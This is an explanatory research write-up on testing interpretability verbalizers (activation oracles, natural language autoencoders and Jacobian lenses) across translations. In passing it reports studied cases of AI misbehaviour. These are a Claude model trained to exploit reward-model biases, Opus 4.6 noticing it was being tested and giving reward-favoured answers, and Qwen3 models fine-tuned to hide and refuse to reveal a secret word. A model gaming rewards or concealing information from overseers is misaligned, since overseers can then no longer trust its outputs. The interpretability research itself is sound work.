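### What an oracle's training teaches it about language

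Each oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | A description of the subject model's instructions, such as its required tone |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Yes" or "No" to a question such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The text just before or just after the hidden states |

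According to the paper's appendix, the seven classification datasets used to train the oracles cover true and false statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, logical inference, named entities and verb tense. Language identification is one of seven other tasks that the researchers kept for testing. The main text gives "a sentence in a specific language" as an example of a text to classify, which suggests, contrary to the appendix, that oracles are trained to identify languages.

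In one of these test items, the text is a Dutch sentence about a genus of sponges and the question is "Is this text written in English?" The oracle receives only one hidden state, from near the end of the text. Oracles did well overall on the seven held-out tasks, while untrained models were close to chance. This makes it plausible that an oracle can name a language without being trained on that task, although the overall result doesn't show how well oracles identify languages in particular.

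A researcher can use an oracle's ability to identify a word's language as a control. If an oracle can't decode the meaning of "nuage" but can still identify the word as French, it received the hidden state in a usable form, and the problem is more specific to the concept. If it can't identify the language either, the whole reading may have failed. Because an oracle takes questions, the researcher can test language and meaning separately, which isn't possible with an NLA.

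Context prediction probably has more influence than the yes-or-no questions on how an oracle handles other languages. The oracle must reproduce nearby text, so the right answer for a French source is also in French. This should teach it to recover French words and write in French, neither of which those questions require. It could also lead an oracle to answer a question about "nuage" with a likely continuation of the French sentence. These are inferences from the task, since Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare languages.

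The texts come from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The paper doesn't report how much of either is in languages other than English. Every training text it prints for the classification tasks is in English. If the whole mixture is mostly English, an oracle might do worse on Thai states because it was trained on few of them, even when the subject model handles Thai well.

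This should be fairly easy to check, because context prediction needs no labels. A researcher could train a second oracle with more Thai text and see whether agreement between English and Thai improves. Karvonen and colleagues already have evidence that context prediction helps in general. They compared two Qwen3-8B oracles, each trained on 400,000 examples. The oracle with 60% context-prediction examples did better on most evaluations than the one with none.

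### Reading an instruction written in code

The closest thing to a change of surface language in these experiments is the use of base64, a code that turns ordinary text into seemingly random letters and digits. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to follow secret instructions in base64. Karvonen and colleagues asked an oracle what the secret instruction was. It answered correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method for reading a model's internal states.

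An oracle can therefore describe content in English even when the input contains no English words for it, as a translation test requires. But base64 is an easier case in one respect. The instructions were encoded English sentences that the models had learned to decode, so the hidden states may well have contained the English wording. A model that processes the French word "nuage", by contrast, need not produce the word "cloud" at any stage.

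The oracle often replied in full sentences, so another model extracted the instruction before grading. Its guidelines cover replies that describe the secret only as "a statement in English", which is the same kind of failure as describing "nuage" as "a French noun".

Wrong answers may be harder to spot than empty ones. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train oracles to express uncertainty, and they warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low. If an oracle can't interpret a hidden state from Estonian text, it will probably name some concept anyway, and in a translation test that answer would look like a difference in meaning between the languages.

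### How an NLA learns to describe a state

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the subject model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the state. It has just the layers up to the one the state came from, followed by a simple learned conversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average squared error

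$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *z* is the explanation and *R(z)* is the rebuilt state. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

A reconstructor that always returned the average state, $\bar{h}$, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

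A plain copy of the subject model writes nonsense at first, because it has never received a middle-layer state as an input token. The researchers therefore start with a simpler task. They cut texts off at random points, save the hidden state at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each shortened text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the state, and the reconstructor learns to predict the state from the summary. This training gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

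Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its explanation lets the reconstructor rebuild the state more accurately, while the reconstructor keeps training on the new explanations.

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be in English, or even to make sense to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit its readability to the summaries and to a penalty on large changes in how the verbalizer writes. The summaries use short paragraphs with bold headings, and the finished NLA's explanations still have that format. The explanations are probably in English because the summaries presumably were too.

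### Why an NLA should mention French more often than English

The squared error counts every part of the hidden state, including any part that encodes the language, so an NLA can lower its error by mentioning the language. A simple model suggests that this lowers the error much more for some languages than for others.

Suppose that a hidden state is a concept part plus a language part, and that a share *p* of the training text is English and the rest is French. If the explanation names only the concept, the reconstructor has to guess the language part. The guess that minimises its average error is

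$$p\,z_{English} + (1-p)\,z_{French}$$

If *D* is the distance between the two language parts, leaving out the language gives a squared error of $(1-p)^2D^2$ for an English state and $p^2D^2$ for a French one. When 90% of the text is English (*p* = 0.9), these are $0.01D^2$ and $0.81D^2$. The error is 81 times as large for the French state, so writing "French" reduces the verbalizer's error a lot, while writing "English" reduces it very little.

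Real states are more complicated than this, and the 90% is invented. But if the training text is mostly English, we should expect the explanation of "nuage" to mention French and the explanation of "cloud" not to mention English. A scorer that compared the whole explanations would count this as disagreement. It would be better to score what they say about the concept and about the language separately.

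Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 while it answered questions from MMMLU, a set of translated exam questions. Of two short excerpts from the NLA's explanations, one mentions "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" and the other mentions a Nigerian exam. Hausa and Yoruba are major languages of Nigeria, so the NLA seems to have identified the right region but not a single language. The researchers used these excerpts to illustrate awareness of being tested, and didn't compare them with explanations of the same questions in English.

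### Translating the explanation into French

The French translation check addresses a different worry, that the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code because they train together. Synonym choice or paragraph order, for example, might carry information that a human reader would never notice. The reconstructor could then rebuild the state well from an explanation whose ordinary meaning had little to do with the result.

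Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in several ways, including translating finished explanations into French. Paraphrasing the explanations or shuffling their points also caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop didn't grow as training continued. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences caused a much larger drop, but shortening removes real information, so the larger drop isn't evidence of a code.

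The reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean, which is encouraging for a translation test. If the English word "cloud" helped only because the two models had learned a special use for it, the French "nuage" should have been a poor substitute.

However, the experiment kept the hidden state fixed and changed only the language of the explanation. A translation test changes the language of the subject model's input and has the verbalizer write a new explanation. An NLA could pass the French check and still fail to interpret French hidden states. For example, it might write an explanation of "nuage" that was wrong in English and equally wrong after translation.

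The reconstructor could help with the missing test. A researcher could use it to convert the explanation of "cloud" into a hidden state, measure how close this is to the real state for "nuage", and then do the same with the explanation of "lemon". If the explanation of "cloud" came closer, it would contain something that also applied to the French word. Only the comparison would be informative, because each distance would include the difference between the two languages.

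### English prompts with Russian answers

The clearest example of NLA output describing language comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian.

The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word "vodka" and its association with Russia weren't necessary for the switch. The NLA's explanations also mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared. They suggested that the model had inferred from subtle cues that the user was a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian.

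They searched for language names in the explanations and found the same early signs in all five transcripts they examined, which covered switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

The pattern led the researchers to suspect the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to guess that language from small traces in the English. The researchers searched for such data and found it. This is better evidence than the champagne test because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour on one prompt. But all five transcripts came from cases where the model had switched languages, so they can't be used to estimate how often an NLA mentions Russian when no Russian reply follows.

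Translated text often keeps traces of the original, such as an unusual word order, and a model might detect them. If a researcher translates French passages into English, the NLA's explanation of the English version could mention French and correctly describe what the model has inferred. To check for this, a translation set could include some passages first written in English and some first written in French. If "French" appears only in explanations of the translated English, the translation is the likely source.

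### Themes and specific details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared an NLA's claims about themes with its claims about specific details. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that a reader could verify, then judge how specific and accurate each was. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA might correctly identify the records as those of the Joseon dynasty. It might also claim that the text mentions a particular king, or cite a source that doesn't appear in the text.

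Claims about themes were more often right, and most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA named *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean annals, when the text was about Korean records but never mentioned that work. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout further training.

If the researcher gave this NLA English and French versions of the Korean text, both explanations would probably mention the Joseon dynasty. They might also name different kings, neither of whom appeared in the text. Two explanations of the English version could differ in the same way, so the researcher should calculate $A_{rep}$ separately for themes and details.

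Checking for repeated claims can filter out some of the errors. The researchers obtained explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Someone running a translation test could keep only the claims that recur within each language, using the same number of positions for each, before comparing languages.

Deleting claims one at a time provides a weaker check. Removing true claims from explanations worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones. But the effect was noisy for individual texts, and false claims related to the subject also helped reconstruction. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty can apparently still help the reconstructor identify the state.

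### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens estimates what a hidden state disposes the model to write, either now or later. Consider a small change to the state at one position and layer. It passes through the remaining layers and changes the final states at that position and at all later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for very small changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages these matrices over positions and over many texts:

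$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where *t* is the position of the change, *t′* is the same or a later position, and *ℓ* is the layer. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and the result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave mostly uninterpretable results in the first third of the layers and showed little besides the next token in the last few. A translation test should use the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

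The averaging across contexts separates what a hidden state generally disposes the model to write from its effect in one particular text. It could also favour English. If most of the texts are English, the average mostly reflects English contexts, where a state for CLOUD is more likely to lead to "cloud" than to "nuage". The lens could then return "cloud" for a hidden state from a French text even if the concept were not specific to any language.

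A researcher could test for this by computing one lens from English texts and another from French ones. The standard lens uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but it outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as ten texts, so a French version would take little text or computation to make. If the French lens still ranked "cloud" above "nuage", the choice of texts would be a less likely explanation for that ranking.

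The lens also returns related concepts. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", the first word in a list, the top tokens included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". A lens reading of "nuage" might similarly include words for rain and sky. Checking only the top-ranked token could therefore miss a correct reading, so it would be better to compare the ranks of the candidate concepts. The researcher should also put each word in a separate prompt. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six earlier words were still among the top 25 tokens at any one point, so an earlier word could be mistaken for a wrong reading of the current one.

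### Swapping Spanish for French

The paper's most detailed experiment on language uses short passages whose language is obvious but never named. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 several kinds of question about each passage, then swapped the lens's representations of two languages and checked whether the answers changed.

The lens assigns each token a direction, $v$. For "Spanish" and "French", the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and use its pseudoinverse, $V^\dagger$, to calculate how much of each the hidden state contains, $c = V^\dagger h$. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, the new state is

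$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

Everything in the hidden state outside those two directions stays the same. The table gives the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
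| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question in essentially every trial. It had almost no effect on the other two, even though the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often for every task. The researchers conclude that the model uses this representation to name the language or reason about it, but relies on something else when just continuing the text.

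The researchers applied the swap only to the question's tokens, so the states for the Spanish passage were intact. The model could have attended to those states when it continued the text, but it could also have done so when it named an author, and there its answer followed the swap. The contrast between the tasks is therefore convincing. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model would have kept writing Spanish if the researchers had also changed the passage's states.

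The experiment separates two things that "Spanish" in a verbalizer's description might mean, that the model has identified the passage as Spanish or that it is about to write in Spanish. The lens returned "Spanish" in both situations, but changing that representation didn't affect the model's Spanish writing. A description that names the correct language therefore may not describe what determines the language of the next word.

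A researcher could also use the same swap to test a verbalizer, by taking the hidden state for "nuage", exchanging "French" for "Spanish", and giving the altered state to an NLA or an oracle. A good reading should still mention clouds. If it also mentioned Spanish, the verbalizer would probably be getting the language from this direction and not from the spelling.

### English words in a Chinese answer

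In another example, a Chinese prompt asks for the opposite of "小" (small), and the model answers "大" (big). In the middle layers, the lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. It also returned the word "Chinese".

The researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model then answered "长", the Chinese word for "long". The English-looking part of the state had evidently influenced the Chinese answer. The logit lens alone could not have shown this influence in the Llama 2 experiments.

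The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers. But changing the direction associated with "big" would alter the Chinese answer whether the model pivots through English or uses a shared concept space biased towards English, so the swap doesn't show which one it does. A verbalizer that describes the state as "big" would be right about the concept in either case.

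This was also a single example. When the researchers made similar swaps in 50 English questions that required an unstated intermediate step, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed as intended in 70% of cases. Without a comparable set of questions in other languages, it isn't clear whether the method works as reliably in them.

They compared the lenses on multilingual prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens found these concepts considerably more often than the logit lens. On the question about "小", the tuned lens mostly returned the final Chinese answer and ranked "big" lower. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because of this behaviour.

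Languages other than English can also appear unexpectedly. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens returned "fake", "fraud" and similar English words, and the Chinese character for "fake". A hidden state can apparently favour words for the same concept in several languages at once, so a scoring rule should accept a correct word in any language and shouldn't treat a Chinese token as a sign that the input was Chinese.

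### When a concept has no single token

The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't return a word that the tokenizer splits. For BLACKMAIL it returned the fragment "black", and for PHOTOSYNTHESIS it returned "phot". A person may recognise these from context, but an automatic scorer would probably count them as errors.

The researchers tested the lens on 126 English questions whose unstated intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. The lens worked well for single-token concepts but became much less accurate as the number of tokens increased. Averaging its scores across a word's tokens didn't help.

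They didn't test how this affects other languages, but the Jacobian lens probably shares the logit lens's bias towards English wherever the tokenizer keeps the English word whole and splits the foreign one. A translation test can still use the English token as a common label for every language, but the bias becomes a problem when the concept has no single token in English either, or when one English word covers several foreign ones.

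The paper describes an extension called the template lens, which gives whole words their own directions. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the subject model's final hidden states over these passages and calculate

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average state before the word *w*, and $\mu$ is the average over all the words. The first factor uses the spread of the states, $\Sigma$, to give less weight to directions that vary a lot, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The template lens identified four-token concepts about as well as single-token ones. It could also exchange names that the Jacobian lens couldn't handle. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer of *Swan Lake*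 from "Russian" to "German".

A researcher could build templates for French words in the same way. But if $\mu$ came mostly from English passages, $\mu_w - \mu$ for "nuage" would contain the difference between French and English as well as the concept, and the template might match any French text. Subtracting the average for French words alone instead should remove most of that difference. The researcher could then apply the English template for "cloud" to French hidden states and check whether it scores higher at "nuage" than at "citron".

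Templates have other weaknesses. Each needs a few hundred runs of the model, and some words rank highly in unrelated texts. Like the tuned lens, templates sometimes return the answer too early and miss the intermediate concept. They also come from states just before the model writes a word, whereas a translation test usually uses the state just after the model reads one.

An oracle lens doesn't need a fixed vocabulary. It uses one model trained to convert phrases into template directions and another trained to propose phrases whose directions sum to approximately the hidden state. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it explained about 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with an NLA's FVE. The researchers suspect that it confabulates less than an NLA because the model that converts the phrases stays fixed and can't adapt to the verbalizer's mistakes, but they don't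 compare error rates directly.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a simpler method to avoid the single-token limit, a fixed list of candidate concepts. The list can include phrases, so SAVOIR could appear as "know a fact" and CONNAÎTRE as "be acquainted with a person".

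## What disagreement between languages reveals

When the descriptions of two translations don't match, the verbalizer may be wrong, but there are five other possible causes. The translations may differ in meaning. The subject model may not have learned one of the words. The concept may be at a different layer or token from the one the researcher read. The hidden state may also encode the language or culture, in which case the descriptions should differ. Or the readings may be noisy.

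In a hypothetical case, an activation oracle reads hidden states from halfway through a subject model. It describes the English "cloud" as "clouds in the sky" and the Estonian "pilv" (cloud) as "an Estonian word to do with medicine". The tokenizer splits "pilv" into "pil" and "v", and "pil" looks like the English "pill". A researcher should rule out other causes, such as this split, before concluding that the oracle can't read Estonian states.

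| Step | Check | Result that would explain the mismatch | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read each state several times | Descriptions vary as much within a language as between languages | Noise |
| 2 | Ask a bilingual speaker | Each description fits its own word | The translations differ |
| 3 | Ask the subject model about the word | It can't explain or use the word | The model doesn't understand it |
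| 4 | Read other layers and tokens | The concept appears there | The reading was in the wrong place |
| 5 | Score concept and language separately | Only the language or cultural setting differs | Language or culture is part of the state |
| 6 | Use a probe, a patch and a second verbalizer | They find the concept in the same state | The verbalizer can't read the state |

The easiest checks come first, and the later checks depend on the earlier ones. If the subject model hasn't learned the word "pilv", a probe's failure to find CLOUD is not evidence about the oracle. Several causes can also operate at once, so finding one doesn't mean that it explains every mismatch.

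### Repeated readings and a bilingual speaker

A single mismatch between languages is weak evidence because two readings of the same state can also differ, so the researcher reads each state ten times. Nine of the English descriptions mention clouds and eight of the Estonian ones mention medicine, so noise explains little of the difference. Noise would be a better explanation if the Estonian descriptions were scattered among clouds, rivers and medicine. The corrected agreement score extends this comparison to a whole translation set.

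An Estonian speaker then confirms that "pilv" has no medical meaning. A Russian speaker, however, would confirm that "arm" is a correct description of "рука", even though the English word in the pair is "hand".

Whole passages are harder to check because a translation can change the style or emphasis while keeping the facts. Ravisankar and colleagues list as a limitation that the benchmarks they used were written in English and then translated by people into the other languages. A researcher could check for such changes by including some texts first written in Estonian, as with the French passages translated into English.

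### What the subject model knows

The next step is to ask the subject model what "pilv" means. The question should come after the word so that it can't change the state the oracle read.

Multiple-choice questions can make a model's understanding look better than it is. Llama 3.1 8B answered 55.4% of the Thai reading questions in the study by Ravisankar and colleagues correctly, with four options per question. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, the share it really knew was

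$$\frac{0.554 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.41$$

The same correction reduces its English score from 80.3% to about 74%. Asking for a definition or a translation leaves much less room for guessing.

A model's wrong answers can also mislead the researcher. Ravisankar and colleagues cite several studies in which models seemed to reach the right answer as an English word in the middle layers, then failed to express it in the language of the task. The researcher should therefore let the model answer in English as well. If the model can explain "pilv" in English but not in Estonian, its activations may still have contained a concept for the verbalizer to decode.

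In the invented case, the model translates "pilv" correctly in 19 of 20 prompts. If it had mistranslated the word in most of them, the oracle's description might have been accurate even though it didn't mention clouds.

### Other layers and tokens

A model can understand a word without representing its meaning in the state that the verbalizer reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an example in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Descriptions from an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs that read two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases, but not the general idea that connected them.

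The choice of token also matters, because a concept can be plain in the text and still be missing from descriptions of nearby states. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

To search for CLOUD, the researcher reads "pilv" at several layers and also reads the token after it. An activation oracle can do this, but an NLA reads only the layer it was trained on, so the researcher would need another NLA or an untrained method such as Patchscopes for the other layers.

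The search should cover the same layers in English, since verbalizers work better at some depths than at others in any language. When *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compared six layers of Qwen3-4B, performance generally improved from early to middle layers. A poor reading of "pilv" at an early layer is therefore informative only if "cloud" is readable there. The number of attempts should also be the same in both languages.

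Here the oracle's descriptions of "pilv" mention medicine at 25% and 50% of the model's depth and nothing specific at 75%. Its descriptions of "cloud" are correct at all three depths, so the layer and token don't seem to be the problem.

### When a description should mention the language

Some descriptions differ because the hidden states differ. The NLA excerpt "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions", from Claude Opus 4.6's answers to translated exam questions, is a possible example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't print the question. If it was in Yoruba, the mention of Yoruba was correct, and a good description of the English version shouldn't contain it. Requiring the two descriptions to match would penalise the NLA for decoding something true. It would also count the early mentions of Russian in the language-switching transcripts as errors.

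A fairer method gives each description separate scores for concept and language. The researcher scores the concept by comparing the descriptions with each other, since it should be the same across translations. The language should usually differ, so the researcher checks it against the language of the input or the expected reply. If an NLA mentioned Yoruba for both the Yoruba question and its English translation, the descriptions would agree more closely, but one of them would be wrong.

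By this method, "Hausa/Yoruba" would get partial credit for the language if the question was in Yoruba. The excerpt also identifies the format, an exam question in the style of the MMLU benchmark, but not the topic, so on its own it would fail the concept score in any language.

A regional label does not always show that the NLA has decoded the language. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one excerpt from the NLA's output was "Indian chemistry exam format". The GPQA question that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print is in English and mentions no country, so the label may have come from the style of the question. A researcher could test this by running the same exam questions in English, Yoruba and Hindi. If "Nigerian" appeared for the Yoruba versions and seldom for the others, the label would depend on the language.

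Researchers can also test whether the subject model uses the cultural information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed the reward to a penalty in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting vector to the hidden state, as they had done with "rabbit" and "mouse". The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, even though the researchers had changed only the words about reward.

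A researcher could adapt this to a question about local prices that the model answers in naira, the Nigerian currency, by deleting "Nigerian" from the description. If the model then stopped answering in naira, the cultural setting had probably influenced the original answer. Deleting the word is a better test than replacing it with "Indian", because the new vector could push the model toward rupees even if the original state contained no country.

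For "pilv", scoring language and concept separately gives the oracle credit for the language but not the concept. Only the last step can show whether the activation contained the concept.

### Testing whether the state contains the concept

One test is to train a linear probe on English states and apply it to Estonian ones. The researcher collects states for 50 concepts, each in many English sentences, and trains the probe to identify the concept. A probe trained on Estonian sentences containing "pilv" ("cloud") could succeed by recognising the word's spelling, but this one can't because the word isn't in its training data.

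This test is a proposal, since none of the studies discussed here applies such a probe across languages. The closest precedent is *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, which trained probes to identify a model's secret word under one kind of prompt and tested them under others. The probes transferred well between many conditions, but the experiments were all in English.

Moving to another language creates a difficulty that a change of prompt may not. Under the additive model, the probe's score for concept *k* is

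$$s_k = w_k \cdot (z_C + z_{Estonian}) + b_k$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and constant that the probe learned from English. The term $w_k \cdot z_{Estonian}$ is the same for every Estonian word but differs from one concept to another. It might raise the score for FOREST every time, so that the probe classified most Estonian words as FOREST even though their concepts were readable. The researcher can largely remove this effect by subtracting the average English state from the English states and the average Estonian state from the Estonian ones, using the same concepts for both averages.

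If the probe then ranks CLOUD first for "pilv", the state contains the concept in a form similar to the English one, so the concept was available to an oracle that can read English states. If MEDICINE ranks second, the medical association was also in the state, and the oracle reported it instead of the stronger concept. A failed probe is harder to interpret because the concept could be absent or have a different form in Estonian.

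Patching can help with that ambiguity, because the subject model may be able to use a form of the concept that the probe can't recognise. The researcher copies the state at "pilv" into a prompt that asks for a French translation. If the output becomes "nuage", and the state for the Estonian word for lemon produces "citron" in the same prompt, the states contain enough to identify the two concepts. As with Patchscopes, though, the layers after the patch may help identify the concept.

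The layer and token determine what a successful patch means. When Ravisankar and colleagues copied English states into Italian runs that had produced wrong answers, patching the last token at the final layer corrected nearly every answer. By then the English state already contained the English run's answer, so this is weak evidence of a shared concept. Patches to the second-to-last token began to work around layer 14 of 32 but did little in the late layers, because the Italian run had already computed its answer. In a Hindi story about a medical student, only a patch at layer 30 corrected the answer, which the researchers attribute to the selection of the next token rather than to a shared meaning.

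A failed late patch doesn't prove that the concept is absent, and a successful one can come from copying the answer. The researcher should patch at the layer the oracle read and at a few layers on either side.

In the invented case, the probe ranks CLOUD first and the patch produces "nuage", so the oracle seems to have missed a concept that was present. One word isn't evidence about Estonian in general. If the oracle misses 40 of 100 concepts that the other tests find in Estonian, but only 5 of the same 100 in English, it probably reads Estonian states badly. If it misses only "pilv", the word's resemblance to "pill" is a better explanation.

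### An oracle that missed a concept in plain reach

Experimental evidence suggests that a trained verbalizer can miss a concept that another verbalizer finds in the same hidden states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to hold one of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without revealing it. Half of the models gave clues to the word when asked, and the other half learned to refuse.

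The researchers then trained a separate activation oracle on the hidden states of each fine-tuned model, and one more on those of the original Qwen3-8B. All the oracles had the same training data and procedure, apart from the model that supplied the hidden states. Finally, they gave each oracle hidden states from a fine-tuned model's responses and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?"

One might expect an oracle to do best on the model it trained with. The table shows results for the models that gave clues and were fine-tuned only on the secret-word game.

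| Model that supplied the oracle's training states | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Training on a model that was hiding "leaf" made the oracle worse at naming "leaf", and the loss was mostly specific to that word. Other models hid both "leaf" and "moon". On these, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. Both oracles received the same states, so the difference must have come from the oracles. The pattern was weaker for models that refused to give clues, and every oracle did worse on those models.

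The concept also seemed to remain inside the oracle, which apparently failed to turn it into the right word. When the models gave clues, a probe on a late layer of the "leaf" oracle identified the secret word 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the original oracle and 20% for guessing. But the logit lens at that layer gave "leaf" a median rank of 3 in the original oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. Removing the "leaf" oracle's learned changes from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability.

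The probe results are less conclusive than they look, because each fine-tuned model contributed states to both the training and test data. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the model rather than the concept. The researchers acknowledge this problem for their probes on the subject models, and it seems to apply to the probes inside the oracles too. The original oracle's 94% score is better evidence, because that oracle named the word from the states that the other oracles misread.

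The study doesn't establish why training had this effect. A plausible reason is that the secret word was present in nearly all of an oracle's training states, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An oracle trained entirely on French text might similarly learn to ignore features that all French states share. This extension to French is speculative, since the study used five English words and one family of models. The study does show that a verbalizer can fail on a particular kind of content while working well on the rest.

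Repeated readings wouldn't have revealed the failure, because the affected oracles often gave most of their probability to one wrong word and could therefore repeat the same mistake. In the "pilv" case, eight of ten readings mentioned medicine, which rules out noise but doesn't make the answer more accurate.

### Changing the verbalizer while the state stays fixed

The most informative comparison in the blind-spot study was between two oracles that read the same states. A translation test can make the same kind of comparison, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* offers a convenient way to do it. A trained adapter turns a hidden state into a short series of vectors that take the place of words in a prompt, and a separate language model, the decoder, uses them to answer a question. The method first trains the adapter to help the decoder reproduce the source text, then trains the adapter and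 a small set of extra weights in the decoder together on questions and answers.

Another model can evidently decode a hidden state about as well as the model that produced it. For hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama decoder scored 0.379 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference answer. The same Qwen decoder scored between 0.354 and 0.377 on models from the Llama, Gemma and Yi families.

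The main evaluation doesn't compare languages, so applying the method to translation sets is a proposal. A researcher could save Llama's states for 100 concepts in English and Estonian, then run both the Llama and Qwen decoders on them. Suppose the Llama decoder identifies 90% of the English concepts and 50% of the Estonian ones, while the Qwen decoder identifies 86% and 78%. The gap between the languages shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8 on the same states, so most of the original gap comes from the Llama decoder and its adapter.

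If both verbalizers did badly in Estonian, it would be harder to tell whether the Estonian states lack the concepts or both verbalizers trained on too little Estonian. Verbalizers that share training data can have the same weaknesses, so the second one should ideally use a different method and be trained on different texts.

Success also calls for some caution, because the Qwen decoder, like an activation oracle, might recover the word "pilv" and translate it itself. The probe is useful here because it has no knowledge of Estonian and so can't do the translation.

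The researchers also tested the decoder without the adapter's output. Its extra weights still helped a good deal on classification questions, because the decoder had learned what the answers usually look like, but they helped much less on questions about specific facts. A translation test should include this control by asking the same questions with no hidden state. Any correct answers would then come from the wording of the question or from habits learned in training. Open questions such as "What is this word about?" should be safer than "Is this word about the weather?"

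If the verbalizer is at fault, more training may fix it, but training on new tasks separately can make it worse at the old ones. A version trained only on classification and summaries had a BERTScore of 0.143 on factual questions. Further training on facts alone raised this to 0.366 but reduced the score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on everything together gave 0.361 on facts and left the original tasks at 0.314. By analogy, a researcher who wants to improve a verbalizer's Estonian should mix Estonian and English examples. Otherwise the English readings could get worse, and the two languages might appear to agree more for that reason alone.

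### Describing the difference between two translations

A researcher could subtract one hidden state from the other and have a verbalizer describe the difference, instead of comparing two descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied whether NLAs, which are trained only on single states, can read such combinations. They tested NLAs for four open models on 30,176 analogies such as "king − man + woman", where the answer should be "queen".

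When the researchers took states at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Because "woman" alone might have led an NLA to mention a queen, the researchers also looked at analogies where descriptions of the third word by itself never contained the answer. Descriptions of the combined vector still contained it 77% to 82% of the time. When the states came from a later token that marks whose turn it is to speak, the descriptions mentioned essentially none of the words.

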